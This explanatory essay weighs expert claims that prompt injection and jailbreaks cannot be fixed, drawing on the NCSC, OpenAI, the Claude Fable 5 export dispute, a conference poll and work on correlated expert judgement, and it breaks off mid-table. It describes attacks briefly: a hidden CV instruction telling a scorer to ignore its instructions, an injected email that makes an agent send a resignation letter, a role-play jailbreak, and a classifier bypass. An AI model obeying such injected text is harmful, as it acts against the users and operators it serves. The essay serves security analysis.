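# How much weight to give expert consensus that an AI security problem is unsolvable

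## What security experts mean when they call a problem unsolvable

Large language models (LLMs) power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as agents, which are LLMs with access to tools such as a web browser or an email account. Attackers can manipulate both with ordinary text, and the two best-known methods are prompt injection and jailbreaking. Nobody has a complete defence against either, and some government security specialists, AI companies and independent researchers say, in differing terms, that one may never exist.

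A hospital deciding whether to let an agent read its mail, or a minister deciding whether a model may stay on sale, can seldom check the technical case that a problem is unsolvable, so they have to rely on experts. Three ideas from the study of judgement bear on how far they should. A consensus is a claim that a group of experts presents as its agreed view. Calibration is how closely the probabilities people state match how often the events occur. About nine in ten of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 90 percent likely come true. Opinions are independent when one person's error doesn't help predict another's, so thirty experts who all rely on the same paper may provide little more evidence than one.

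Expert consensus is hard to weigh without knowing what the experts are claiming. "Unfixable" has at least four meanings in these debates, and people on opposite sides often mean different things by it.

### One stream of text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens, predicts the next one, adds it to the end and repeats. As Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), everything goes into that one sequence: the instructions from the company that built the application, the user's question, the conversation so far, the web page an agent has just opened, and the model's own working notes.

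Developers try to separate the parts of the stream with role tags, which mark whether each stretch of text came from the operator, the user, or an outside source through a tool. The tags also rank these sources. The operator's instructions take priority over the user's, and the model should use fetched material to inform its answer but never treat it as instructions. But the tags are also tokens, and whether the output respects the ranking depends on what the model learned in training.

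Ye and colleagues tested how well the tags work by wrapping identical passages of web text in different tags and training small classifiers on the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags in place, the classifiers gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning. The average was 83 percent with all the tags removed, and 85 percent with the entire conversation inside user tags. The result depended on the style of the text, and the tags made almost no difference. The gardening conversation is a case study of one fairly small model, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others.

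Prompt injection exploits this weakness. In this attack, text from a third party, such as a web page or email, makes a language model act against its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C on the website of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. If the system obeys, it has treated part of the CV as a command rather than as data.

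A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to get a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Suppose a school's homework helper is told to give hints but never full answers. A pupil asks it for a short play in which a maths teacher reads out the solution to exercise 4, and it writes the play. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, whereas in a prompt injection the user is often the victim and may never find out. Usage varies (Ye and colleagues count jailbreaks as prompt injections when the user's text imitates a higher-ranking role), but the two need different remedies. An operator can ban an abusive user, but that doesn't stop prompt injections, because anyone can put text on a web page.

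Developers train models to resist injected commands, and it helps. But Ye and colleagues point out that a model can resist in two ways. Either it detects that the text came from outside, in which case the phrasing doesn't matter, or it matches the text to attacks from its training, in which case a new phrasing may get through. They conclude from their own results and other people's tests that current defences rely mainly on matching.

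### The comparison with SQL injection

The NCSC's argument starts with SQL injection, an older flaw that looks very similar. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In the 1990s and 2000s, many websites built their commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could get the database to run it. Attackers used this to copy or alter whole databases. In both cases the system treats somebody's data as an instruction. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, has noticed that many security professionals therefore assume the same sort of remedy will work.

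The remedy for SQL injection is the parameterised query. The developer sends the database a command with blanks and supplies the visitor's text separately, as values for the blanks. The database never interprets those values as commands, whatever they contain. This works because databases already handle instructions and data differently, so developers have a boundary to enforce.

An LLM has no such boundary. David C writes that inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". Training the model to put instructions first, or marking outside text as data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have. David C therefore concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. The post borrows the old term "confused deputy", which means a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers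 can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but the post describes LLMs as "inherently confusable".

The post's wording is less uniform than that phrase suggests. The official who wrote it says that total mitigation "may never" come, that there is "a good chance" it won't, and that "the risk can't be mitigated". The last claim is introduced with "I'd argue", and much of the post is advice on how to reduce the risk. The post is also one official's signed argument, so citing it as the agreed finding of a national agency overstates its authority.

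The argument shows convincingly that the fix for SQL injection can't carry over to LLMs as they now work, but it doesn't rule out another fix. Ye and colleagues' experiments fit the argument well, since they found no firm boundary inside the models where the designers had intended one. But they tested current models, and developers can at least try to train away a fault that researchers can measure. David C also recommends safeguards outside the model. One simple rule is that an LLM handling text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. An agent that reads email from strangers would then have no access to any tool that its owner wouldn't give a stranger. The agent may still follow injected instructions, but it can do much less harm.

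### OpenAI's version

Two weeks after the NCSC post, OpenAI published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent that can click and type for the user. To look for weaknesses, OpenAI trained an LLM to attack the agent, rewarding it for success. The attacking model could test a draft injection on a simulated copy of the agent, review a full record of what the agent did, and revise the draft before committing to it. In one attack found this way, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions to send a resignation letter. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter.

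OpenAI used what it found to retrain the agent and strengthen the safeguards around it, but still wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Its reasons only partly overlap with David C's. It grants that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult, but it mainly compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which persist because the people behind them keep adapting. It still expects to "materially reduce real-world risk" by finding attacks before outsiders do, and its stated goal is an agent that users can trust like a capable, security-conscious colleague. Meanwhile, it advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, check each request for confirmation, and give it narrow tasks.

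### Four readings of "unfixable"

David C and OpenAI seem to agree, and a journalist could fairly write that both expect prompt injection never to go away entirely. Whether they agree on anything that would help a hospital is less obvious. The word "unfixable" can carry any of these claims:

- No defence will stop every possible attack (the perfect-defence reading).
- No fix exists for models built as they are now (the architecture reading).
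- Nobody will find an adequate fix by a stated date (the dated reading).
- Nobody can make the remaining risk low enough for a given use (the acceptable-risk reading).

Each reading needs its own kind of evidence. No run of successful tests can refute the perfect-defence reading, because the next attack might always succeed. The architecture reading could be true this year and irrelevant in five if developers change the design. A dated claim is the easiest to score, because anyone can check it once the date passes, which also makes it the most useful for judging someone's calibration. The acceptable-risk reading depends on the use. A risk that is trivial for an agent that picks films may be intolerable for one that pays invoices, and two people who agree on every technical fact can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

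Whether SQL injection counts as solved depends on the reading. On the architecture reading it is solved, because developers can prevent it by writing queries with parameters, without needing a new kind of database. On the perfect-defence reading, applied to the web as a whole, it is still unsolved. The attacks peaked around 2010, by David C's account, and are now rare on websites, but any programmer who pastes a visitor's text into a command reintroduces the vulnerability. On the acceptable-risk reading it was solved long ago for most users, who keep their records in SQL databases with little worry about the remaining risk. On the dated reading, the answer depends on the deadline: a pessimist in 2000 would have been right to predict that the web would not get the problem under control within ten years, but wrong to predict the same for twenty-five.

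The statements about prompt injection can be sorted the same way. "Inherently confusable" belongs to the architecture reading, as does the complaint of Ye and colleagues that current defences leave prompt injection "a perpetual whack-a-mole problem". David C's "may never be totally mitigated" and OpenAI's "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" are both hedged claims about perfect defence. On acceptable risk, David C says only that an LLM may be the wrong tool if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI comes close to the opposite view, at least for a browser whose user takes some care, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. Neither gives a date. The closest is OpenAI's remark that it expects to work on the problem "for years to come", which no outcome could prove wrong.

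So the two statements support each other on the claim that no defence is perfect. They don't amount to a consensus that the risk can't be reduced to an acceptable level, which matters more to somebody choosing software.

### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026 a similar confusion arose over jailbreaks, with much more at stake. On June 9 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with heavy safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor an exchange and block dangerous requests. Three days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, as Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS. That same day the government ordered Anthropic to cut off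 access for every foreign national. The company couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

The official reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Reuters saw and Dawn described. Anthropic replied that the letter gave no specifics. It said Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It also said that when it ran the same tasks on other models, many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could write the demonstration. The government published little about the finding, so most outsiders had to rely on people who had read Amazon's report. The reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that many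 of the security experts who had read it thought the government had overreacted.

WIRED reported that government officials wanted guardrails that nobody could circumvent, and that independent experts said this could not be done. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, described a smaller request. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to resolve "the jailbreak", in the singular, and had reluctantly imposed the restrictions after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proved less than cooperative. Amodei maintained that the bypass didn't amount to a jailbreak that would free the model of its guardrails. A developer can block one known technique in weeks, but it can't demonstrate that no other technique exists, as the request WIRED described would require.

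"We suspect that perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible," Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* quoted the sentence without "We suspect." Anthropic added that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak in time, one that unlocks a wide range of abilities at once. Its policy was to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to monitor for the ones that got through. The company argued that if a single narrow bypass were reason enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one.

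The outside experts who took Anthropic's side were mostly addressing the acceptable-risk question of how much harm the jailbreak could do. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders signed. According to SC Media, the signatories described models of the Mythos class as "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good", and maintained that the jailbreak had enabled nothing more than secure code review. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that nobody could hand Fable the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs, and that only the Mythos models could turn demonstration code into fully autonomous attacks. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, had seen a copy of Amazon's findings and came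 closer to calling the problem unfixable, but was describing a trade-off. Axios reported Moussouris's view that every available fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

The dispute ended on June 30, when the Commerce Department withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, much as Moussouris had predicted. Anthropic also said that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is harder to say what the government had found inadequate on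 June 12.

Nothing on the public record suggests that the government got guardrails that nobody can circumvent. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the three undertakings in Lutnick's letter, based on a copy seen by Reuters: Anthropic was to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls. The formal basis for lifting them was an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That wording suggests the government judged the risk acceptable, but it doesn't show whether the government had changed its mind about the technology. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s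 Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that the politics of the reversal remain unclear, including how much the fear of losing ground to foreign rivals mattered.

Anthropic worded its own claim in two ways. On June 12 it said that perfect resistance was "not currently possible", which leaves room for a later model or a better method and fits the architecture reading. On June 30 it said that it was "probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust", which is a perfect-defence claim with no time limit. A footnote to the June 30 post compared jailbreaks with the vulnerabilities that every piece of software has. Both times, Anthropic presented the point as one it had already made when it launched Fable 5, so it seems to have treated the two wordings as a single claim.

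Anthropic has also proposed grading jailbreaks by severity. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has begun to draft a scale on which it would place jailbreaks in five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The grade depends on how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. Reviewers may raise the grade these scores produce but not lower it. Anthropic would clearly benefit from a standard under which a minor bypass is no reason to recall a product, but the government has shown some interest too. The Miami Herald, citing Politico, reported that the White House and the company were drafting a joint framework for judging AI security risks.

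One example in the draft is Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been rated serious. Today the same jailbreak would be rated zero, even though the model's behaviour is the same, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

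## Who is asked, and how independent their opinions are

Nearly 150 security leaders signed Alex Stamos's open letter in defence of Fable 5. How much more weight the letter deserves than Stamos's opinion alone depends on how the other signatories reached their view. The same is true of any group that calls prompt injection unfixable.

Agreement counts as evidence because people whose mistakes are unrelated rarely make the same one. Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right on 49 percent of the questions and both wrong on 9 percent, so when they agree, they are right about 84 percent of the time. If the second judge instead copies the first, they always agree but are right only 70 percent of the time, the same as one judge alone. A reader who sees only that their answers match can't tell whether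 the second judge copied.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, extended this reasoning to larger groups in 1785. His jury theorem covers groups that choose by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. Under those assumptions, a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to choose the right answer, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each member is right 70 percent of the time, a group of three is right 78 percent of the time and a group of 11 about 92 percent.

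The result depends heavily on both assumptions. If each of the 11 judges is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 25 percent of the time, and adding judges makes the majority even less likely to be right.

### Counting correlated experts

Voters who never meet may still not have independent opinions. As Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), they may have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods, and whatever misleads one of them will tend to mislead the rest. Their remaining mistakes may well be independent once the shared evidence is held fixed, which would satisfy one assumption of Condorcet's theorem. But the theorem also assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters who rely on misleading evidence are more likely to be wrong. Experts on prompt injection have all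 watched defences fail. If those failures are a poor guide to what engineers will build later, asking more people who know about them won't reveal it.

A short calculation shows how much correlation costs. Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity. Each one's error has an average of zero and a variance (the usual measure of spread) of σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances, which here means n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of rσ². Averaging divides the sum by n, and therefore its variance by n²:

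variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m independent experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts, which is how many independent experts would carry as much information as the correlated group:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985). As the number of experts, n, grows, the equivalent number of independent experts, m, approaches 1/r but never exceeds it, where r is the correlation between the experts' errors.

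| Correlation of errors (r) | 5 experts | 22 experts | 150 experts | Upper limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 22 | 150 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, 22 experts are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and adding another 128 raises that number by less than 0.1. The formula gives only a rough sense of scale, because it assumes that all experts are equally accurate and equally correlated, and because it applies to numerical estimates, whereas "unfixable" is closer to a yes-or-no verdict.

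For AI security experts, r is unknown. Measuring it would take a long run of forecasts by the same people, checked against what happened. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, collects figures from other fields. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages, the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Studies in medicine found 0.76 to 0.79, and studies of economic modelling 0.82 to 0.96. These figures can't be used directly in the formula because they are correlations between forecasts, not between errors, and two excellent forecasters will agree closely because both are usually near the truth.

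Broomell and Budescu also modeled where such agreement comes from. The most important factor was how strongly the pieces of evidence correlated with one another. That is a concern here because much of the published evidence on prompt injection is of the same kind, namely reports of successful attacks on language models.

### The ICLR poll

Public claims that a problem is unfixable seldom come with a list of the people behind them, so an informal poll from 2025 is unusually useful. For *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, Jagielski (2025) asked people at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, for the worst outcome of prompt injection they expected that year, and reported their answers. He listed 22 people he asked about prompt injection and two more he asked about bad outcomes in general. Of the 22, seven were at ETH Zurich, six at Google DeepMind and three at Carnegie Mellon. Google, Anthropic,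 OpenAI, Harvard and the University of Maryland had one each, and one person was independent.

Jagielski sorted the answers into clusters, and people could appear in several. The two biggest were malicious code and data theft. In the first scenario, a coding agent reads a malicious file from the internet and writes harmful code, which the user accepts. In the second, an agent with access to private data and a way to send it out, such as email, follows an injected command to leak it. The headings list 12 people for code and 11 for data theft, but the names under them total 11 and 12. Five people named widespread influence, such as hidden text on a web page that gets an AI search engine to recommend a particular coffeemaker. Three mentioned money, and one mentioned self-driving cars but wanted the deadline moved to 2026.

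Five people also appear in a cluster headed "Prompt injection won't be that bad". Four of them are in other clusters too, which is consistent, since somebody can name the worst outcome they expect and still expect it to be minor. Some thought attackers would have easier methods, and Yiming Zhang of Carnegie Mellon thought people wouldn't yet give agents enough access for an attack to do much harm. A couple of people also disputed the code scenario, telling Jagielski that coding agents mostly work within one trusted codebase and that an insider who wanted bad code in it could write it themselves.

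Nobody was asked whether prompt injection could be solved. Jagielski remembered only one person mentioning defences, Edoardo Debenedetti of ETH Zurich, who was first author on a paper proposing one. He wrote that the others' silence could be read as an implicit belief that there would be no bulletproof solution in 2025.

He added that the belief could mean either that no such defence would exist or that one would exist but nobody would deploy it. He also pointed out that the question itself might explain the silence. The worst outcome will almost certainly happen on a badly defended system, so a respondent who expected one company to solve the problem completely would still have answered with a disaster at another. An optimist and a pessimist would both have left defences out, so the silence is very weak evidence of which of them Jagielski was talking to. A headline that 22 experts agreed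 prompt injection was unsolvable would have badly misreported the poll, and even the implicit prediction ran only to December.

With a correlation of 0.5 between respondents, the poll would be equivalent to about 1.9 independent opinions, but shared employers alone don't justify a figure that low. The 22 people form 231 pairs, and only 39 of those pairs share an employer. If the correlation is 0.8 between colleagues and zero between everyone else, the average over all pairs is about 0.14, and the effective number of opinions is between five and six. For that number to fall to two, people at different institutions would also have to make the same mistakes, which would happen if they all relied on the same papers and the same experience.

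### Scoring the predictions

The implicit prediction was right. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported breaking all 12 of the defences they tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). That December, David C warned organisations that no product could fully remove the risk and told them to beware of any that claimed to "stop" prompt injection. But the prediction was easy, because its deadline was only months away and almost no security measure meets the standard it used, "bulletproof".

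Juliette Pluto of Google DeepMind made a more specific prediction. She expected that no story about a prompt injection in the wild would run in two major publications, such as the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. Anyone with access to the archives can search for one, but they would have to decide what counts before they could score the prediction. A job applicant who hides instructions in a CV is injecting prompts in the wild, and it isn't obvious whether Pluto would have counted a feature about such applicants.

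Zhang guessed that damage would total less than $10 million by the end of the year. One documented loss above that amount would refute the guess. Adding up smaller known losses couldn't confirm it, because victims may not report an attack or even notice it. The indirect evidence favours Zhang, since in December 2025 David C was still writing that a wave of breaches "may follow" if companies built AI into their products carelessly.

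The experts in the big clusters named a type of attack without saying how bad it would be, so their answers can't be scored. Jagielski expected that the question might have no clear answer in hindsight. None of the answers he published included a probability, so we can't tell from the poll whether these experts are well calibrated.

### The same names again

Four of the people Jagielski polled (Nasr, Carlini, Pluto and Jamie Hayes) later co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, which is some of the best evidence that the poll's implicit prediction came true. The paper has 14 authors, nine of them at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Another author, Florian Tramèr, was at ETH Zurich, as were a third of those polled.

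Nasr's employers show how small this field is. Jagielski listed Nasr at Google DeepMind, and the paper listed OpenAI. When Nasr presented the paper at Stanford in June 2026, the Stanford Security Lab (2026) programme listed Anthropic. Johann Rehberger, a researcher known for attacking AI agents, gave a keynote the same morning, and Tramèr gave another after lunch.

David C's post for the NCSC draws on the same group of researchers. It links to *The Attacker Moves Second* and ends by thanking Rehberger for discussions. David C recommends a paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich on defences that work through the design of the system, and a follow-up by some of the same authors. To show how serious the problem is, the post cites the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks and puts prompt injection first for applications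 built on LLMs.

A reader who treats the poll, the paper and the NCSC post as three separate sources will count some of the same people and experiments more than once. The overlap is not improper, since few people know the subject well, and an official who wants to understand it ought to read Nasr and colleagues and talk to Rehberger.

The overlap is also only partial. David C's comparison with SQL injection is based on how the technology works and would hold without the paper. OpenAI drew partly on attacks against its own browser, and Ye and colleagues drew on activity inside models, so a reader who has all three has more than one kind of evidence.

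Other claims have less support. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) wrote that "we know" preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, and linked to a paper. Bruce Schneier is one of the best-known writers on computer security, so others will probably repeat the claim. The first commenter, A Nonny Bunny, replied "We do?" and objected that the paper was really about jailbreaks and didn't prove that prompt injection was impossible to prevent. The commenter found it plausible that models with a single stream of tokens would always be confusable, but thought that other architectures could avoid the problem. The commenter was therefore willing to accept the architecture reading of "unfixable" but wanted better support for the perfect-defence reading. An anonymous commenter carries no authority, but anyone can check this objection against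 the paper.

### What a follower's opinion adds

If a reader has already taken Nasr and colleagues into account, it isn't obvious how much an NCSC official's trust in them should matter. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave a strict answer to the general question in *Experts* (2001). He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and argued that a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even if the guru, and therefore each follower, is usually right.

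The argument uses a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If the guru would endorse a claim 70 percent of the time when it is true and 30 percent of the time when it is false, the guru's endorsement has a ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. A second person's endorsement multiplies this by another ratio, which is the probability that this person agrees with the guru when the guru is right, divided by the probability that they agree when the guru is wrong. A blind follower always agrees, so both probabilities are 1 and the total stays at 2.3. For a fully independent judge as good as the guru, the second ratio is also 2.3, and the total rises to about 5.4.

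Even a follower who agrees with the guru only 80 percent of the time adds nothing if they do so regardless of whether the guru is right, because their ratio is 0.8/0.8. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". To add anything, the second person must be more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. Somebody who agrees 90 percent of the time when the guru is right and 60 percent when the guru is wrong has a ratio of 1.5, which brings the total to 3.5. They might discriminate this way because they ran their own experiment, or because they went through the guru's reasons, looked for objections the guru had missed, and found that the reasons held up.

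Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested to Goldman that people could assume independence until they had a reason to doubt it. Goldman disagreed because, even when two experts don't influence each other directly, it is extremely common for a third to have influenced both. The acknowledgements and links in the NCSC post are a fair example of this.

David Coady's *When experts disagree* argues that the principle behind Goldman's guru example "is not in general true". According to Alves and Posselt's *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Coady's main example is a weather forecaster. If several sensible people who know the forecaster's record all rely on the forecast, a stranger gains a reason to trust it. Even though none of them knows any meteorology, they may be good judges of forecasters.

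Coady is right about the example, but Goldman's formula can accommodate it. The stranger doesn't know whether the forecaster is any good. A good forecaster makes true predictions more often and is also more likely to attract sensible followers, so a true prediction is more likely than a false one to have such followers. That makes their ratio greater than 1. The effect fades as the stranger learns more about the forecaster directly. So David C's citation ought to matter to a hospital manager who has never heard of Nasr or Carlini, since the manager learns from it that a competent official takes them seriously. It should matter much less to somebody who has read the paper and can judge it.

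Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 and rejected the idea that wholly dependent opinions carry no weight. According to Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, Lackey distinguishes two ways of relying on a source. Some people check that the source is reliable and watch for reasons to doubt it. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence and thinks that such a person's agreement adds support because they have checked the source. Others repeat the source uncritically. Lackey thinks their agreement is worthless because they are being irrational, so no special rule about dependence is needed to explain it.

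Zach Barnett replies with a hypothetical case. Dawn judges a chicken's sex by how it moves its head, while millions of other people judge by how it struts. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, nobody misapplies them, and everyone has equally good grounds for trusting their own. When a chicken walks by, Dawn says it's female and the millions say it's male. The odds that it's male are about even, because only two methods are in use and they disagree. Agreement among the millions doesn't make it almost certain that the chicken is male, even though none of them is copying anyone else.

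Barnett concludes that the weight of agreement depends on whether it was predictable. If knowing one person's opinion would let you predict another's with certainty, the second opinion adds nothing to the first, however carefully the second person reasoned. This test seems to suit security experts better than Goldman's guru example, because hardly any of them copy their views from a leader. Many do share the method of attacking a defence, breaking it, and expecting the next one to break too. The method has a good record, but a reader who knows that an expert uses it can predict that expert's view of the next defence.

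### Invitations and incentives

Whoever chooses the experts can make their agreement predictable without meaning to. Jagielski asked people he met at a conference, and most of them worked in or near machine-learning security. An open letter is more selective because it lists only people who agreed to sign. Stamos's letter carried nearly 150 names, but that total doesn't show how many others read it and declined. A closed gathering is even harder to assess because it often works under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who else was there or who said what. Outsiders then can't trace shared employers and shared papers, as they can with Jagielski's poll.

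Organisers could get more information from the same number of people by inviting some who think differently. Broomell and Budescu describe a 1978 result by Robin Hogarth that the best person to add to a group may be one who lowers the average correlation between members' opinions, even if somebody else has a better individual record. For a panel on whether prompt injection is fixable, that might mean inviting someone who designs processors or programming languages instead of a sixth attack researcher. Such a person may know less about LLMs, but has probably seen other systems come to separate data from instructions.

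A group's interests can also push it towards one answer. Goldman considers these interests among the easier things for an outsider to check, and cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of the papers sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies.

People who work on prompt injection can have incentives both to overstate and to understate the problem, sometimes within one company. A firm that sells a filter gains if customers think the filter stops attacks, but it also gains if they are frightened of attacks. An AI company wants buyers to believe that its agents are safe enough to use, but it also benefits when the public accepts that some attacks will always get through. Anthropic, for example, argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall Fable 5.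 Researchers who specialise in attacks build careers by breaking defences, though whoever solved the problem would become famous. *The Attacker Moves Second* had two authors at HackAPrompt, which runs contests in attacking AI models, and a third at a firm called AI Sequrity Company. These affiliations don't make the paper's results wrong, and other people can check the results by rerunning the attacks. Incentives matter more for opinions about what will never be possible, because those can't be checked by experiment.

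Goldman worried most about a bias that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete with other fields for money may all overstate their findings to outsiders. If they do, asking a second expert, or an expert on experts, doesn't help. An outsider needs some record that doesn't depend on the researchers' opinion of their own field.

OWASP's specialists have ranked prompt injection first for three years running, but it comes twelfth in the public record of incidents, according to RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026). The gap could mean that the specialists exaggerate, that victims fail to notice or report attacks, or that OWASP is ranking what could happen while the record covers what already has. It also fits what Pluto and Javier Rando of ETH Zurich told Jagielski in 2025, that attackers would have easier ways to get what they wanted. If they were right, prompt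 injection could be as hard to fix as the experts say and still cause less trouble than several problems that are easier to fix.

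## What group discussion does to expert judgement

Most consensus statements come from people who talked to each other before they agreed. Even if they each start with an independent opinion, their opinions are no longer independent after the discussion. That can be a good thing, because people change their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones.

In decades of experiments by psychologists and economists, contact with other people has sometimes made groups' judgements worse, sometimes made groups more confident but no more accurate, and sometimes helped enormously. Much of the difference depends on whether someone with the right answer can show the others that it is right.

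### Going along with the others

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each student sat with six to eight people who seemed to be fellow subjects but were working for Asch, and answered aloud after hearing nearly all of them. On certain rounds these accomplices all gave the same wrong answer. Asch's 123 subjects answered wrongly on 36.8 percent of those rounds, according to *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023).

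Franzen and Mader repeated Asch's experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern and five accomplices per group. They got an error rate of 33 percent, or 25 percent when they paid for correct answers. A meta-analysis they cite found an average error rate of 25 percent across 44 close replications. So the effect is real, but most answers are still correct. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists present their findings, points out that about 68 percent of the answers on Asch's rigged rounds were independent and that some subjects never gave in.

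*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) distinguishes people who outwardly go along with the majority to avoid trouble from those who take its answer as evidence and change their minds. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard tried to separate these motives in 1955 by comparing groups whose members could see each other with groups that answered anonymously. Anonymity weakened conformity but didn't remove it.

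Conformity makes a joint statement weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions. Some people may have signed to avoid trouble while privately doubting the statement, and others may have signed sincerely but partly because their colleagues did.

Asch's lines were easy to judge, but Baron and colleagues varied the difficulty in an experiment that Franzen and Mader describe. They gave 90 people eyewitness tasks alongside two accomplices who both answered wrongly. When the task was easy, the chance of winning $20 cut the error rate by about half, to 15 percent. When it was hard, the same reward made people conform more. The sample was small, but the result makes sense, since a person who badly wants to be right and can't tell which answer is correct will look to the others. Judging whether any future design will stop prompt injection is harder than any line-up task, and experts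 who answer in public have strong reasons to want to be right, so they may conform more too.

### Cascades

People can also agree on a mistake when each of them reasons correctly and none feels any pressure. Anderson and Holt (1997) showed this with two urns in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. In the usual version, urn A holds two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, while urn B holds two marked *b* and one marked *a*. The experimenter secretly picks one of the urns, each equally likely. Subjects take turns to draw a ball, put it back and announce which urn they think it came from. The others hear the guess but don't see the ball, and everyone who guesses right gets paid.

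Each *a* doubles the odds of urn A and each *b* halves them. Suppose that the urn is really B, and that six people draw *a, a, b, b, b, b*:

| Person | Private draw | Draws the person knows or can infer | Probability of urn A | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | *a* | 2/3 | A |
| 2 | *a* | *a, a* | 4/5 | A |
| 3 | *b* | *a, a, b* | 2/3 | A |
| 4 | *b* | *a, a, b* | 2/3 | A |
| 5 | *b* | *a, a, b* | 2/3 | A |
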